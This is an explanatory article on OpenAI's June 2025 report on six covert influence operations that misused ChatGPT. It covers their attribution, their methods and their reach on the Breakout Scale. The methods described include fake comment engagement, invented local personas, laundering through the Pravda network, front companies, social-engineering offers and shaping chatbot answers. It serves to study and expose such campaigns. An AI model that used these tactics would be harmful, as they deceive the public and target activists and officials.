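# Influence operations in OpenAI's June 2025 threat report: Sneer Review, Uncle Spam and others

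## The report, the six operations and who was behind them

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, bans people who use its models for fraud, hacking, surveillance or covert political persuasion. A few times a year it publishes a threat report, a set of case studies describing accounts it has banned, who seems to have run them and what they managed to do. The series began in February 2024, and by October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks.

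The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* contains ten case studies. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, is the first of its five listed authors. OpenAI dates the report 5 June, a little over three months after the previous edition of 21 February. But NPR, the American public broadcaster, gave the publication date as Wednesday 4 June, and OpenAI later reissued cases on separate web pages dated 1 June.

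Six of the report's ten cases are influence operations. OpenAI's investigators named five of them Sneer Review, High Five, VAGue Focus, Helgoland Bite and Uncle Spam. The sixth, STORM-2035, already had a name because Microsoft had tracked it since 2024. The other four cases concern job fraud in a style associated with North Korea, a Russian-speaking malware developer, two hacking groups linked to China, and a recruitment scam that probably operated from Cambodia. OpenAI gave four of the ten cases a likely Chinese origin: the hacking case and three of the influence operations (Sneer Review, VAGue Focus and Uncle Spam).

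An early NPR story, republished by the San Diego station KPBS as *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*, misstates these numbers in its photo caption. The caption says OpenAI took down ten influence operations, four of them "likely run by the Chinese government". There were six influence operations, and OpenAI did not attribute any of them to the Chinese government. The story's text correctly describes ten malicious operations of various kinds, four of which likely originated in China. OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025), one of the pages it later reissued, also contains an error. Its summary line gives the operation's target as a Taiwanese social media influencer, but the operators attacked a Taiwanese game.

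### What makes an influence operation covert

OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), which reported the company's first ban of STORM-2035, defined covert influence operations as attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes "while hiding the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". The definition does not require falsehood, so an operator, a person who runs the operation's accounts, can post only sincere-sounding opinions and still fall under it. One STORM-2035 post praised diversity and called for Latinos to raise their voices against exclusion, a view many real people hold. The deception was in the persona, the invented identity under which the operator posted. The account presented itself as a Latino in the United States, but its text came from someone prompting ChatGPT in Persian.

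Covert influence operations differ from open propaganda, misinformation and ordinary marketing. A state broadcaster that argues its government's case under its own name is producing propaganda openly. Misinformation is false content, even when the people spreading it believe it. A covert operation can also spread misinformation, as when Sneer Review's operators spread a video falsely accusing the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. Ordinary marketing may exaggerate, but it isn't covert as long as the audience can tell that somebody is selling something.

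High Five is a borderline case. OpenAI connected it to Comm&Sense Inc, a commercial marketing company in the Philippines. The operation produced thousands of short comments, most of them praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or mocking Vice-President Sara Duterte. No foreign power appears in the case, and public relations firms often promote politicians openly for money. OpenAI seems to have been unsure how to classify the activity, since the executive summary calls it "comment spamming" while the case study carries the heading "Covert IO" (for influence operation). The heading is the better description because the comments came from dozens of TikTok accounts with almost no followers and from Facebook accounts that typically had no friends, all posing as unconnected citizens. The same praise would have been campaigning if the firm had posted it under its own name or its client's.

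### What OpenAI can see

Each case study has four headings. "Actor" identifies whom the investigators banned and where those people seem to be. "Behavior" covers how the operators used ChatGPT and where the results appeared. "Completions" describes the text the model returned in answer to their prompts. "Impact" gives an estimate of how far the material spread, which for influence operations usually includes a rating on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of that spread.

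The middle two headings cover information that a social network could not supply. Its staff can see accounts and posts, and may notice that a group of accounts acts in coordination, but they do not see the prompts that produced the posts. OpenAI's investigators have the prompts and the drafts, and they search the public internet for the same text. For Sneer Review, they also had an internal performance review that the operators had asked ChatGPT to write. It described how the operators had built and run the operation, including logging in to each account to check that it worked. The investigators compared this document with the accounts they had found on social media, and the two matched closely.

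The February edition, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), argues more generally that AI companies can connect activity that looks unrelated from either side, because they sit between the upstream services an operator needs, such as email, and the downstream platforms where the material appears. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) gives an example. Microsoft had already reported some of the operation's websites. OpenAI could tell from the ChatGPT accounts that the people writing for those websites were also writing for a set of personas on X. After OpenAI passed the information on, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account in the set belonged to an Iranian network it had disrupted in December 2022.

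However, OpenAI has limited visibility into what operators do outside ChatGPT. VAGue Focus's operators used ChatGPT to polish and translate a letter to a US senator about a nomination, but OpenAI could not establish whether anyone sent it. In a case from February, operators used ChatGPT to debug code for a surveillance tool that appeared to run on other companies' models, and OpenAI could not tell whether or where they had used the tool.

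### Who ran the six operations

Attribution is a judgment about who is behind an operation, made with a stated degree of confidence. The table lists OpenAI's wording for each case and the evidence it published.

| Operation | Origin, in OpenAI's words | Target | Published evidence for the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | "Likely China-origin" | A Taiwanese game, a Pakistani activist, US debate over foreign aid | Prompts mainly in Chinese; topics close to Chinese state interests; one user's unverified claim to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department |
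| High Five | "Philippines-origin" | Philippine politics | A connection to Comm&Sense Inc; sales pitches and commercial marketing copy from the same accounts |
| VAGue Focus | "Likely China-origin" | US and Europe | Prompts in Chinese, mostly during mainland business hours; Chinese characters left on a front company's English website |
| Helgoland Bite | "Apparently originating from Russia" | Germany's 2025 election, the US and NATO | Requests to translate messages from Russian into German; a Telegram channel whose posts reappeared on a Moscow-linked site |
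| Uncle Spam | "China-origin" | Both sides of US political disputes | A lead from Meta, which had reported on the same actor in 2022 |
| STORM-2035 | "Likely Iran-linked" | US, UK, Ireland, Venezuela | Prompts in Persian; continuity with the operation OpenAI banned in August 2024 |

Most of this evidence indicates where the operators were and which language they worked in, not who employed them. Somebody who prompts in Chinese during office hours could be a civil servant, or could work for a contractor with one government client and ten commercial ones. In a more complicated case from OpenAI's February edition, Latin American news sites published anti-American articles with bylines that named an individual and, in some instances, a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication. "Likely origin" allows for any of these arrangements, while "run by the government" means that the state was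 in charge. Journalists still treat the first as if it meant the second. A year after the NPR caption, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, wrote of "China-backed operatives" where OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) has "a PRC-origin network" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China).

Sneer Review has the strongest evidence of a state link among the three Chinese operations, because of the user who mentioned the Propaganda Department and because the operators had ChatGPT write an essay in the style of an official public security document. Both pieces of evidence come from what the operators typed about themselves, and OpenAI said it had no independent evidence for the user's claim. The evidence on VAGue Focus calls for the same caution. Its operators posed as three organisations, including a news outlet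 and a consultancy, and described them as fronts for intelligence collection. Some of those descriptions appeared in what looked like marketing material, where the operators had reason to exaggerate. The stray characters on the consultancy's website are in the traditional script, which is standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not on the mainland, so they indicate little more than a Chinese-speaking web designer.

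The Telegram channel adds a little evidence about who ran Helgoland Bite. A site in the Pravda network regularly copied the channel's posts word for word, and VIGINUM, the French government's service against foreign digital interference, had identified that site as part of a Moscow-linked operation it called Portal Kombat. The copying shows that the site's owners found the channel useful, but not that the same people ran both. OpenAI dropped the word "likely" when describing Uncle Spam's origin, yet it published almost no evidence of its own on this and relied on Meta, which had noted in a 2022 report that the actor posted during the Chinese working day. Posting times may become less useful as evidence, because Uncle Spam's operators asked ChatGPT for the best times to post.

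OpenAI was most direct about who was behind High Five. It wrote without a hedge that the activity "was connected to Comm&Sense Inc", but did not explain how it knew. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) repeats the sentence and adds that the mix of political and commercial copy fits a PR firm with several clients. It refers to an unnamed "presumed current client". Nothing OpenAI published shows that the president's office paid for the comments or knew of them, though Marcos's camp is an obvious guess because the comments favoured him. Cabalza (2025), in *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive*, reported for the Philippine Daily Inquirer on 10 June that the paper had asked Comm&Sense for comment and had received no reply. The story has no comment from the government either.

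Iran had responded to an earlier accusation. In August 2024, Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) described Iranian activity around the American election, including Storm-2035's fake news outlets. Iran's mission to the United Nations denied the charges and described the country's cyber power as purely defensive, according to The National's *Iran hackers and cyber groups step up efforts to influence US election* (2024).

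Outside evidence weighs against that denial, and STORM-2035 is now by far the best supported of the six attributions. *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) examined three websites that Microsoft had named. All three shared an internet address with a fourth site, notourwar.com, which had published an apparently invented story about American whistleblowers at a naval base in Crete. Four days later the story appeared word for word on IUVM Press, an outlet related to domains that the US Justice Department had seized in 2020 as serving Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) drew a similar connection from different evidence, describing five ChatGPT accounts that had produced material for both IUVM and STORM-2035.

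*Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani* (O'Connor, 2026) describes how the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found four X accounts posing as young people in Belfast. It came across them in late 2025 while reviewing its own collection of Iranian state-aligned accounts, and later learned that OpenAI had cited the same four in its June report. X's location feature showed all four connecting through a private network in the Netherlands, from Android apps in Iran or "Western Asia". X warns that such data can mislead, but here it agrees with separate evidence from OpenAI, the Persian prompts. The accounts were all created on 16 August 2024, the day OpenAI announced its first ban of the operation, which strongly suggests that the operator was replacing what it had lost.

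Murray and Linvill (2026), in *From Texas to Tehran*, disclosed a wider set of at least 62 accounts and tied it to the Revolutionary Guard. O'Connor treats this set as part of the same operation. The Jerusalem Post reported that metadata placed eight of the set's nine Instagram accounts in Iran. Murray and Linvill's attribution is more specific than OpenAI's, which was only "likely Iran-linked" and named no arm of the state.

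### Emily Bender's criticism

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticized both OpenAI's reporting and the press coverage of it in *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, a newsletter post that the National Education Policy Center republished. She began with the NPR story, whose only sources were Nimmo and OpenAI's own reports. She argued that such coverage lets OpenAI pose as the defender against a Chinese enemy, which helps its lobbying because American AI companies often warn that regulation would hand the lead to China. She said it also draws attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for the tool the operators used, and from other harms such as fraud at home and chatbots that worsen mental health crises. She also objected to the surveillance involved, in which a private company reads what people type and reports on some of them in the name of the national interest, without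 needing a warrant.

OpenAI named a Telegram channel, a marketing company and VAGue Focus's three fronts, and printed screenshots of posts, so outsiders can check some of its claims. They checked its attribution of STORM-2035, which held up. OpenAI also marked the claims it could not verify. It placed five of the six operations in the two lowest categories of the Breakout Scale, which counts against the idea that it was trying to exaggerate the threat from China. But it did not identify the five TikTok channels at the centre of High Five, as Cabalza noted, and for Sneer Review the June report offers little evidence beyond OpenAI's own statements and screenshots.

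Low ratings also suit OpenAI, because they rebut the charge of scaremongering and suggest that ChatGPT did no great damage in the wrong hands. Bender's point about lobbying needs little inference, because the executive summary of the June report opens by citing OpenAI's submission to the US government's AI Action Plan and its case for "democratic AI" against authoritarian regimes. OpenAI's interest became more direct in June 2026, when it reported Chinese-origin campaigns against American data centers and against OpenAI itself. It found no sign that the campaigns had shifted opinion, but Nickel and colleagues expected the findings to help Republicans and pro-AI voices who blame foreigners for the opposition to data centers. These interests don't make the findings false, but they do bear on which cases OpenAI chooses to publish, and nobody outside the company can see the ones it leaves out.

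Careful attribution does not answer Bender's remaining points. She notes that OpenAI has refused to watermark ChatGPT's text with a hidden pattern that would let others recognise it, and a well-documented ban after the fact does not address that. Surveillance is a deeper problem, because OpenAI's investigators could connect Sneer Review's performance review to its TikTok accounts only by reading what a user had typed in private, and they have the same access to everyone else's conversations.

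## How the operators used ChatGPT to deceive

Apart from the smear of Mahrang Baloch, most of the text that OpenAI published from the six operations is opinion or slogan, and sincere people could have written much of it. The operators instead deceived readers about how many people agreed with a post, where its author lived, which outlet it came from, or what an organisation was for.

### Manufactured engagement

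Manufactured engagement means comments, likes or followers that an operation produces itself to make its posts look popular. Sneer Review's operators usually published a post from a "main" account, often created just for that post, and then replied to it from other accounts. For a TikTok video welcoming the closure of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, ChatGPT wrote the channel's name, the subtitles and every comment visible in OpenAI's screenshot. One TikTok account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and others with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English. Anyone who looked closely would have noticed the mismatch, but the operators only needed enough comments to make the posts look popular.

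The operation is named after its attack on Reversed Front, a Taiwanese board and video game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. In the mobile version, released in April 2025, players join Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet, the Uyghurs or another faction to overthrow the Communist regime, although the games site Aftermath notes that they can also choose to lead the Party. The operators had ChatGPT write dozens of critical comments about the game in Chinese. Then they posted a long article on an online forum, claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. The game surely has sincere critics too, so the article may have been partly true, but the operators had produced some of the evidence for it themselves.

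Days after OpenAI's report came out, the Hong Kong police publicly warned people not to download the same game and told them to uninstall it if they already had it. By the morning of 11 June it had disappeared from the city's App Store. Global Voices' *Hong Kong police inadvertently promote a Taiwanese online game* (2025) reports that the game's makers said it had been the store's most downloaded app the evening before, and that Google recorded more than 20,000 searches for it in 21 hours. Nothing published connects the police to Sneer Review. The episode suggests why somebody might prefer covert criticism that seems to come from players to an official condemnation, which publicises the game.

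Baloch had publicly criticized Chinese investment in Balochistan, her home region in Pakistan. After a TikTok account and a Facebook page posted the video with the false accusation, the operators used ChatGPT to write short comments about it in English and Urdu. OpenAI counted 220 generated comments. The TikTok video displayed 199 comments, which suggested to OpenAI that AI had produced most of the visible reaction.

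Generated comments seem likely to have made up a majority of the 199 on TikTok, but the two numbers alone don't prove it, because the operators could have posted none of their 220 ChatGPT drafts there. To reach a majority, they had to post at least 100 of the drafts, a little under half. OpenAI found many of the network's comments on TikTok and printed a screenshot of shocked reactions under this video. The operators also had no obvious other place to post the drafts, since a Facebook copy of one of the network's TikTok videos, probably this one, had no comments. However, OpenAI did not publish how many of the 199 comments it had matched to drafts, and in its later web version of the case it mentions only "hundreds of short comments". Even if every comment matched a draft, that would not show who watched the video or whether anyone believed it.

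The operators wrote comments both supporting and opposing the closure of USAID. Some of the supportive comments also criticised US tariffs, arguing that they had caused so much economic hardship that the country had to give up foreign aid.

High Five was run by a marketing company, and its operators worked more like an advertising agency. They gave ChatGPT social media posts about political events, especially ones involving President Marcos, and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then asked it for many comments on each theme, typically of up to ten words, in English or in Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Many comments contained emojis, and some called Vice-President Duterte "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in the *Shrek* films.

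On TikTok, the operators ran five channels promoting Marcos's agenda, which started in mid-February 2025 and carried the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other accounts posted these comments on the channels, perhaps to make them look more popular. On Facebook, the operators commented under news reports by mainstream outlets such as ABS-CBN, which had no known part in the operation. They wrote in their prompts that they aimed to inundate the comment sections, so that people reading ordinary news would think the public seemed to favour the president. The Facebook comments are probably harder to recognise as fake because the outlet and the story are genuine. After OpenAI banned the first accounts, the operators apparently tried several times to regain access.

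### False local personas

Uncle Spam's operators invented American veterans who criticized the president, and used ChatGPT's image generator to make logos for their profiles, including a "Veterans for Justice" logo for a Bluesky account. Such a background can matter more than the posts themselves, because a veteran critic has a standing in American politics that someone writing from an office in China lacks. The operators also wrote posts for and against tariffs, and often produced material from across American politics in a single session.

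OpenAI thought the operators probably wanted to exploit existing divisions rather than promote an ideology. The tariff posts fit this reading well, but the veteran personas fit it less well because OpenAI mentions only ones who opposed the administration. The operators may have wanted to damage the administration in particular, or they may have had pro-Trump personas that OpenAI did not describe.

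Uncle Spam's operators also repeatedly asked for code to collect user profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and for help analysing the profiles for personal characteristics and ties to organisations. Such data could help them choose an audience, copy the way real veterans present themselves, or monitor critics. OpenAI suggested that the operators may have wanted to sort people into categories, but did not report whether they ran the code.

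STORM-2035's operators used ChatGPT to write tweets about a dozen at a time, then posted them on X while posing as residents of the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Venezuela. Many of the profile pictures showed young women with their faces hidden behind a phone, and some of these seem to have come from Pinterest. The Scottish personas supported independence, the Irish personas called for reunification and the "expulsion" of the British, and the Latino personas in the United States attacked Donald Trump's immigration policy.

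Some posts did not suit the personas. Accounts posing as Latinos, which otherwise posted about discrimination in America, wrote that Iran's military strength had forced Washington to negotiate. These posts were deliberate, since the operation regularly praised Iran. But an account that usually wrote in English about Scotland posted in Spanish about Israeli strikes on tents in southern Gaza, which looks like a mistake. Somebody may have logged in to the wrong account.

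In 2024 the same operation also wrote long articles for five websites and ran a persona on Instagram. A year later, OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) found its public comments only on X and noted that the operators seemed to be trying harder to keep different lines of work separate. They had good reason to, because OpenAI had connected the websites to the X personas in 2024.

Operators were still pretending to be locals in 2026. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans of various backgrounds to criticize data centers.

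### Laundering

Laundering means reposting content in a way that obscures its source. NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications research centre, models the idea on money laundering and divides it into three phases: placement, in which someone manipulates the original information; layering, in which a series of intermediaries distorts it further; and integration, in which the result becomes part of public debate.

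Helgoland Bite's operators posted their texts on a Telegram channel called Nachhall von Helgoland ("Echo of Helgoland"), named after a German island in the North Sea. They presented the channel as an independent, locally run German news outlet. The Pravda network's German site copied posts from the channel, including one about a meeting between Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, and Alice Weidel of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), under a headline that called the AfD Germany's future.

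VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), the French agency's first report exposing the Pravda network, described at least 193 sites that produced nothing original and republished material from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and the websites of local institutions. Most of this was automated. Five sites aimed at Western countries published 152,464 articles in under three months of 2023, and what appeared to be automatic translation rendered the name of the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". By spring 2026 the network had more than 150 sites and translated material into over 80 languages, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). The European Union imposed sanctions in 2025 on Tigerweb, the Crimean company that runs the network, and on its founder, but the sites kept publishing.

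DFRLab calls the copying laundering because it brings sanctioned outlets such as RT to European readers through other websites. The word fits Helgoland Bite less well. VIGINUM found that the network's French site named its source at the bottom of every article, and if the German site did the same, a reader could trace an article back to the Telegram channel. The reader could not see who ran the channel, but the operators had hidden that before the copying began. The StratCom definition also requires further distortion of the text, which verbatim copying does not produce. The copying did give the operators a second outlet for their claims, one that search engines could find. VIGINUM saw sites in the network reach the top of Google's results for narrow queries about current events.

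A case from February 2026 comes closer to laundering in the full sense. Twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels reported that Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy had told Belgium's prime minister in a call that the situation at the front was catastrophic. They credited the story to Radio Prima, a local Belgian entertainment station. DFRLab found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reporting the call and concluded that it probably never took place.

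Pravda does not need an agreement with the people whose posts it copies. *A third of their content ends up on Pravda* (2025), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, examined the 25 Telegram channels that the network's sites for Spain cited most, leaving out channels with direct ties to the Russian state or its media. Thirteen of the channels did not clearly indicate who ran them. The sites republished an average of 35 per cent of each channel's posts, usually within five to ten minutes. That speed suggests an automatic feed, but somebody still has to choose the channels. VIGINUM found that the network drew on some very small and recent ones, including a French-language channel with 474 subscribers. Nachhall von Helgoland could have entered the feed in the same way, with or without its operators' knowledge.

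On X, Helgoland Bite's operators supported the AfD directly. One post called for a German "DOGE ministry", named after the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to assess politicians once the AfD was in power and reclaim expenses from any it judged unfit. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence firm, reported that other operations attributed to Russia were also promoting the party ahead of the 2025 election.

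The operators also asked ChatGPT for public information about German opposition activists and bloggers, including how to contact them. Some of the chat-style messages they had it translate into German discussed when to post, and others mentioned payments. The recipient presumably read German, but OpenAI's *Operation "Helgoland Bite"* (2025) does not identify this person or explain who was paying whom.

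### Front organisations

The operators of VAGue Focus hid their real purpose behind three front organisations: Focus Lens News, BrightWave Media Europe and Visionary Advisory Group (VAG). They presented Focus Lens as an independent European news outlet and VAG as a geopolitical consultancy in Turkey, with a website in Turkish and English. Several X accounts that posed as Focus Lens journalists also listed VAG as an employer or affiliation. The operators could therefore approach strangers as reporters seeking information or as consultants able to pay.

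A later operation of Russian origin took content from others to make its front, a supposed institute called IBI, look real. OpenAI found that IBI's website carried an article by Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford University, that Cambridge University Press had published. The site credited another piece, on migration governance, to an Australian professor of food science, though the text appeared to come from the Migration Policy Institute.

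VAGue Focus combined its influence operation with social engineering, which means deceiving a chosen person into giving information or access. The operators had ChatGPT translate into English Chinese instructions in which VAG offered $2,000 an hour for an interview about US economic and financial policy. They also had it translate offers to pay for classified documents. Other translated messages asked for advice on bulk messaging and on getting past encrypted messaging platforms' checks for bots, so the operators may have been planning to contact many people.

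OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) confirms only the public part of this. OpenAI found X accounts that posted the operators' texts and replied to journalists and researchers to try to start conversations. Other messages appeared to be private, and OpenAI did not find them in online searches. It had no evidence that the operators had sent the offers of money or that anyone had responded, so it is uncertain whether the offers were sent, as it is with the letter to the US senator. The drafts are good evidence of what the operators were preparing to do, but not that anyone received an offer or sold a document.

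Later cases make the scheme more credible. In June 2026 the US Justice Department announced the seizure of 13 websites belonging to fake consulting companies, which it linked to suspected Chinese agents. According to the FBI's affidavit, the conspirators had been creating the sites since November 2023 and used invented personas, stolen identities and AI-generated photographs to recruit current and former government and military employees. That month, the security services of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also warned that Chinese intelligence officers were posing as recruiters and consultants. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) mentions fake "cover companies" located outside China, and VAG also presented itself as a company based outside China.

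The Washington think tank FDD (2026) cites a report that a supposed Singaporean consultant offered $10,000 to a staff member of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (Arab News, 2026) notes that China has repeatedly rejected such accusations as fabrication and slander. No published evidence connects these cases to VAGue Focus, and the method is older than ChatGPT. According to FDD, a Singaporean named Dickson Yeo built similar front companies on LinkedIn a decade earlier to recruit intelligence sources.

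### Performance reviews and sales pitches

Three of the operations also used ChatGPT for office work. Sneer Review's performance review included timelines and the platforms the operators were targeting. Their essay in the public security style was about how members of China's security organs should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. High Five's operators produced statistical analyses and sales pitches, including one for the operation itself, and VAGue Focus's operators drafted what looked like marketing material. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes another set of accounts, probably in China, that had ChatGPT edit work reports.

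Such documents can reveal more about an operation than its posts do, because an operator who wants help with a report has to explain the work to ChatGPT. High Five's pitches, for example, mentioned five TikTok channels, and OpenAI's investigators found all five.

Like VAGue Focus's operators, those who wrote performance reviews had a reason to exaggerate, because people write such reviews to please a superior. ChatGPT may add to the exaggeration, because it readily turns a few notes into a confident account of a successful project. Outsiders can check claims about what the operators did by looking for the accounts and posts, but claims of success are harder to trust. A count of comments on High Five's channels, for instance, would have included the ones the firm had written itself.

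VAGue Focus's marketing material described using machine learning, language processing and automated data collection to identify influential people and topics on social media. It also described running fake campaigns and recruiting intelligence sources. OpenAI could not verify these claims. The activity it observed was broadly similar, but on what it called a "strikingly small scale", with nine X accounts and one web domain.

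## How far the operations reached

An operation's output is how much it posts and from how many accounts, such as the nine X accounts that OpenAI found for VAGue Focus. Its reach is how many people outside the operation see its material and how far they spread it, and its effect is any change in what those people think or do. Output is weak evidence of reach. High Five produced thousands of comments, but OpenAI could confirm almost no reach. None of the comments its investigators found online had more than nine replies, likes or shares, and most had none.

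Effect is the hardest of these to establish. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the think tank of a French business school, argues that the only rigorous test of influence is whether behaviour changed from what it would probably have been without the operation. It treats views, shares and narratives only as steps towards that comparison. For High Five, a researcher would have to estimate what Filipinos would have thought of President Marcos if nobody had posted the comments. OpenAI published no such estimate for any of the six operations. High reach would not show that an operation had changed anyone's mind, but OpenAI's reach figures do set a rough upper limit on effect, because a tweet that 200 people saw cannot have changed many minds.

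### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated all six operations on a scale from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, a paper that Brookings, a think tank in Washington, published in 2020. Nimmo was then director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. The paper sorts operations into six categories:

1. The material spreads within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads within one community on several platforms, or through several communities on one platform.
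3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The paper's subtitle refers to measuring "impact", but the first five categories describe reach. Brookings presented the scale as a way to gauge an operation without measuring changes in its targets' behaviour. Category 6 covers both an effect (a policy response) and a kind of content (a call for violence), which an operator could post without anyone seeing it. The category numbers are only ranks, so an operation in Category 4 did not necessarily reach twice as many people as one in Category 2.

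Nimmo co-wrote OpenAI's June report, so he was helping to rate his employer's cases on his own scale. The report's wording differs slightly from the paper's. It describes Category 2 as activity on multiple platforms with little evidence that real people picked up or widely shared the content. It measures reach by authentic engagement, meaning reactions from real people outside the operation, rather than by the paper's communities.

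OpenAI put STORM-2035 in Category 1 because it found no real users passing the tweets on. The operation's personas addressed Scots, Irish people, Latinos in the United States and Venezuelans, all on X, and counting those audiences as communities would put it in Category 2. OpenAI's choice seems right, since an operation can address a community without spreading through it. But the rating covers only what OpenAI saw, and the wider set of accounts that Murray and Linvill disclosed also included some on Instagram.

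### The six ratings

| Operation | Category | Figures behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035 | 1 | 150–350 views for a typical tweet, with no likes, shares or comments |
| Uncle Spam | 2 | Few or no likes and reposts on most X posts; some accounts with thousands of followers |
| VAGue Focus | Low 2 (public activity only) | Nine X accounts, one of them with 17,000 followers |
| High Five | 2 | Five TikTok channels with 6,000–12,000 followers each; from under 100 to over 1 million views per video |
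| Helgoland Bite | Upper 2 | 1,755 Telegram subscribers; over 27,000 followers on X |
| Sneer Review | Low 3, if the figures are authentic | 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos combined; about 10,000 views for a typical tweet from the main account |

Follower counts are the least reliable figures here. VAGue Focus's 17,000 followers belonged to the Focus Lens News account, which began under another name in November 2014, tweeted for three days and then went silent until mid-2024. OpenAI considered this typical of an account taken over for a new purpose. If so, its followers may never have chosen to follow Focus Lens. Uncle Spam's followers barely reacted to its posts, and OpenAI could not tell whether those followers were real. OpenAI gave no history or view counts for Helgoland Bite's X account, so its count of 27,000 followers is just as uncertain.

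Sneer Review has the highest rating and the weakest evidence for it. The operators wrote many of the comments under their own posts, so the likes and views are suspect too. One of their Facebook videos had over 1,000 likes but only 21 shares and no comments, which OpenAI thought pointed to fake engagement. Some sellers charge less than $10 for 1,000 likes, according to the report's case study of a recruitment scam, so all 25,000 likes would cost under $250. OpenAI did not report that the operators bought any. It did say it would lower the rating if more evidence emerged that most of the likes and views were fake, so the low Category 3 rating is best read as a maximum.

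The operators tried a few longer posts on Reddit. One received 44 upvotes, and two others were blocked or removed from the forums. OpenAI thought the operation was still at an early stage when it banned the accounts.

High Five's operators generated several hundred comments for one ABS-CBN news post on Facebook, which received about 23,000 comments in all. If "several hundred" means between 300 and 900, and the operators posted every one, their share was roughly 1.3 to 3.9 per cent. Given that small share, OpenAI's verdict that the attempt to inundate the comment sections was "at best, partially successful" is generous. The same number of comments would have dominated a post with a small audience, as Sneer Review's comments may have done under its video about Mahrang Baloch.

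### Hard cases

At least one High Five video had more than a million views, yet OpenAI put the operation in Category 2, below Sneer Review. A STORM-2035 operator would need between 2,900 and 6,700 typical tweets to get that many views. OpenAI advised caution about the video's view count because the operators had posted so many fake comments on the channels. But even a million real views would not necessarily have raised the rating. The categories are based on where material spreads, and a video that a million Marcos supporters watch on TikTok has stayed on one platform and perhaps in one community. Sneer Review had apparent engagement on both TikTok and X, while High Five's Facebook comments had next to none. The ratings are therefore consistent, but they don't necessarily rank the operations by audience size.

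The Pravda network's German site regularly copied Helgoland Bite's Telegram channel. Copies on an allied site are closer to extra output than to reach, so counting websites would overstate how widely the posts spread. The copies don't count towards Category 4 because the site isn't a mainstream outlet. OpenAI rated the operation at the upper end of Category 2, which allows for some additional readers without treating the copying as a breakthrough. OpenAI didn't publish how many people read the copies.

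The scale is least useful for VAGue Focus, whose operators wanted information from a small number of well-placed people. If one official had sold them a classified document, the operation would have succeeded, but its public posts would still have belonged in Category 2. OpenAI acknowledged this by rating only the public-facing part and saying that it had too little evidence to assess the rest. It did infer from the operators' use of ChatGPT that few targets had replied, presumably because the operators would have needed help translating the answers. The inference fails if they used another translation tool or if a target read Chinese.

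Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, made a related objection in April 2025, after banning a business that ran fake political personas on social media for paying clients. Such operations try to join a community and build relationships there over time, so they do not aim for viral posts, which might even expose them. Anthropic called for new frameworks to use alongside the Breakout Scale when evaluating them. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, quotes this passage and proposes such a framework. It would consider community integration, conversations between individual people and AI, and information inside the models themselves. For example, an operation that shaped a chatbot's answers could reach people even if none of its own posts spread.

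A later OpenAI case supports the objection. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, whose operators had written a plan for Facebook that emphasised trustworthy personas with ordinary daily lives. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and clerks, and drafted messages urging a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. If the YouTuber had agreed, the operation would have gained a real person's voice and audience through one private exchange. The scale would reflect that only after the video had spread, and only if somebody could connect it to the operators.

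EU DisinfoLab, a research organisation that studies disinformation, has compared the Breakout Scale with other frameworks, such as the Impact-Risk Index and the Response-Impact Framework, and found that they do not share a vocabulary for what they measure. The Breakout Scale has the advantage of needing only public evidence, which is available as soon as a post appears. Outsiders who can find the accounts can repeat the rating and disagree with it. People outside an operation cannot easily observe relationships that develop in private messages, so a scale that covered them would depend much more on the word of the company that read the messages. The Breakout Scale also gives investigators a plain way to report that an operation failed.

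### Operations disclosed in 2026

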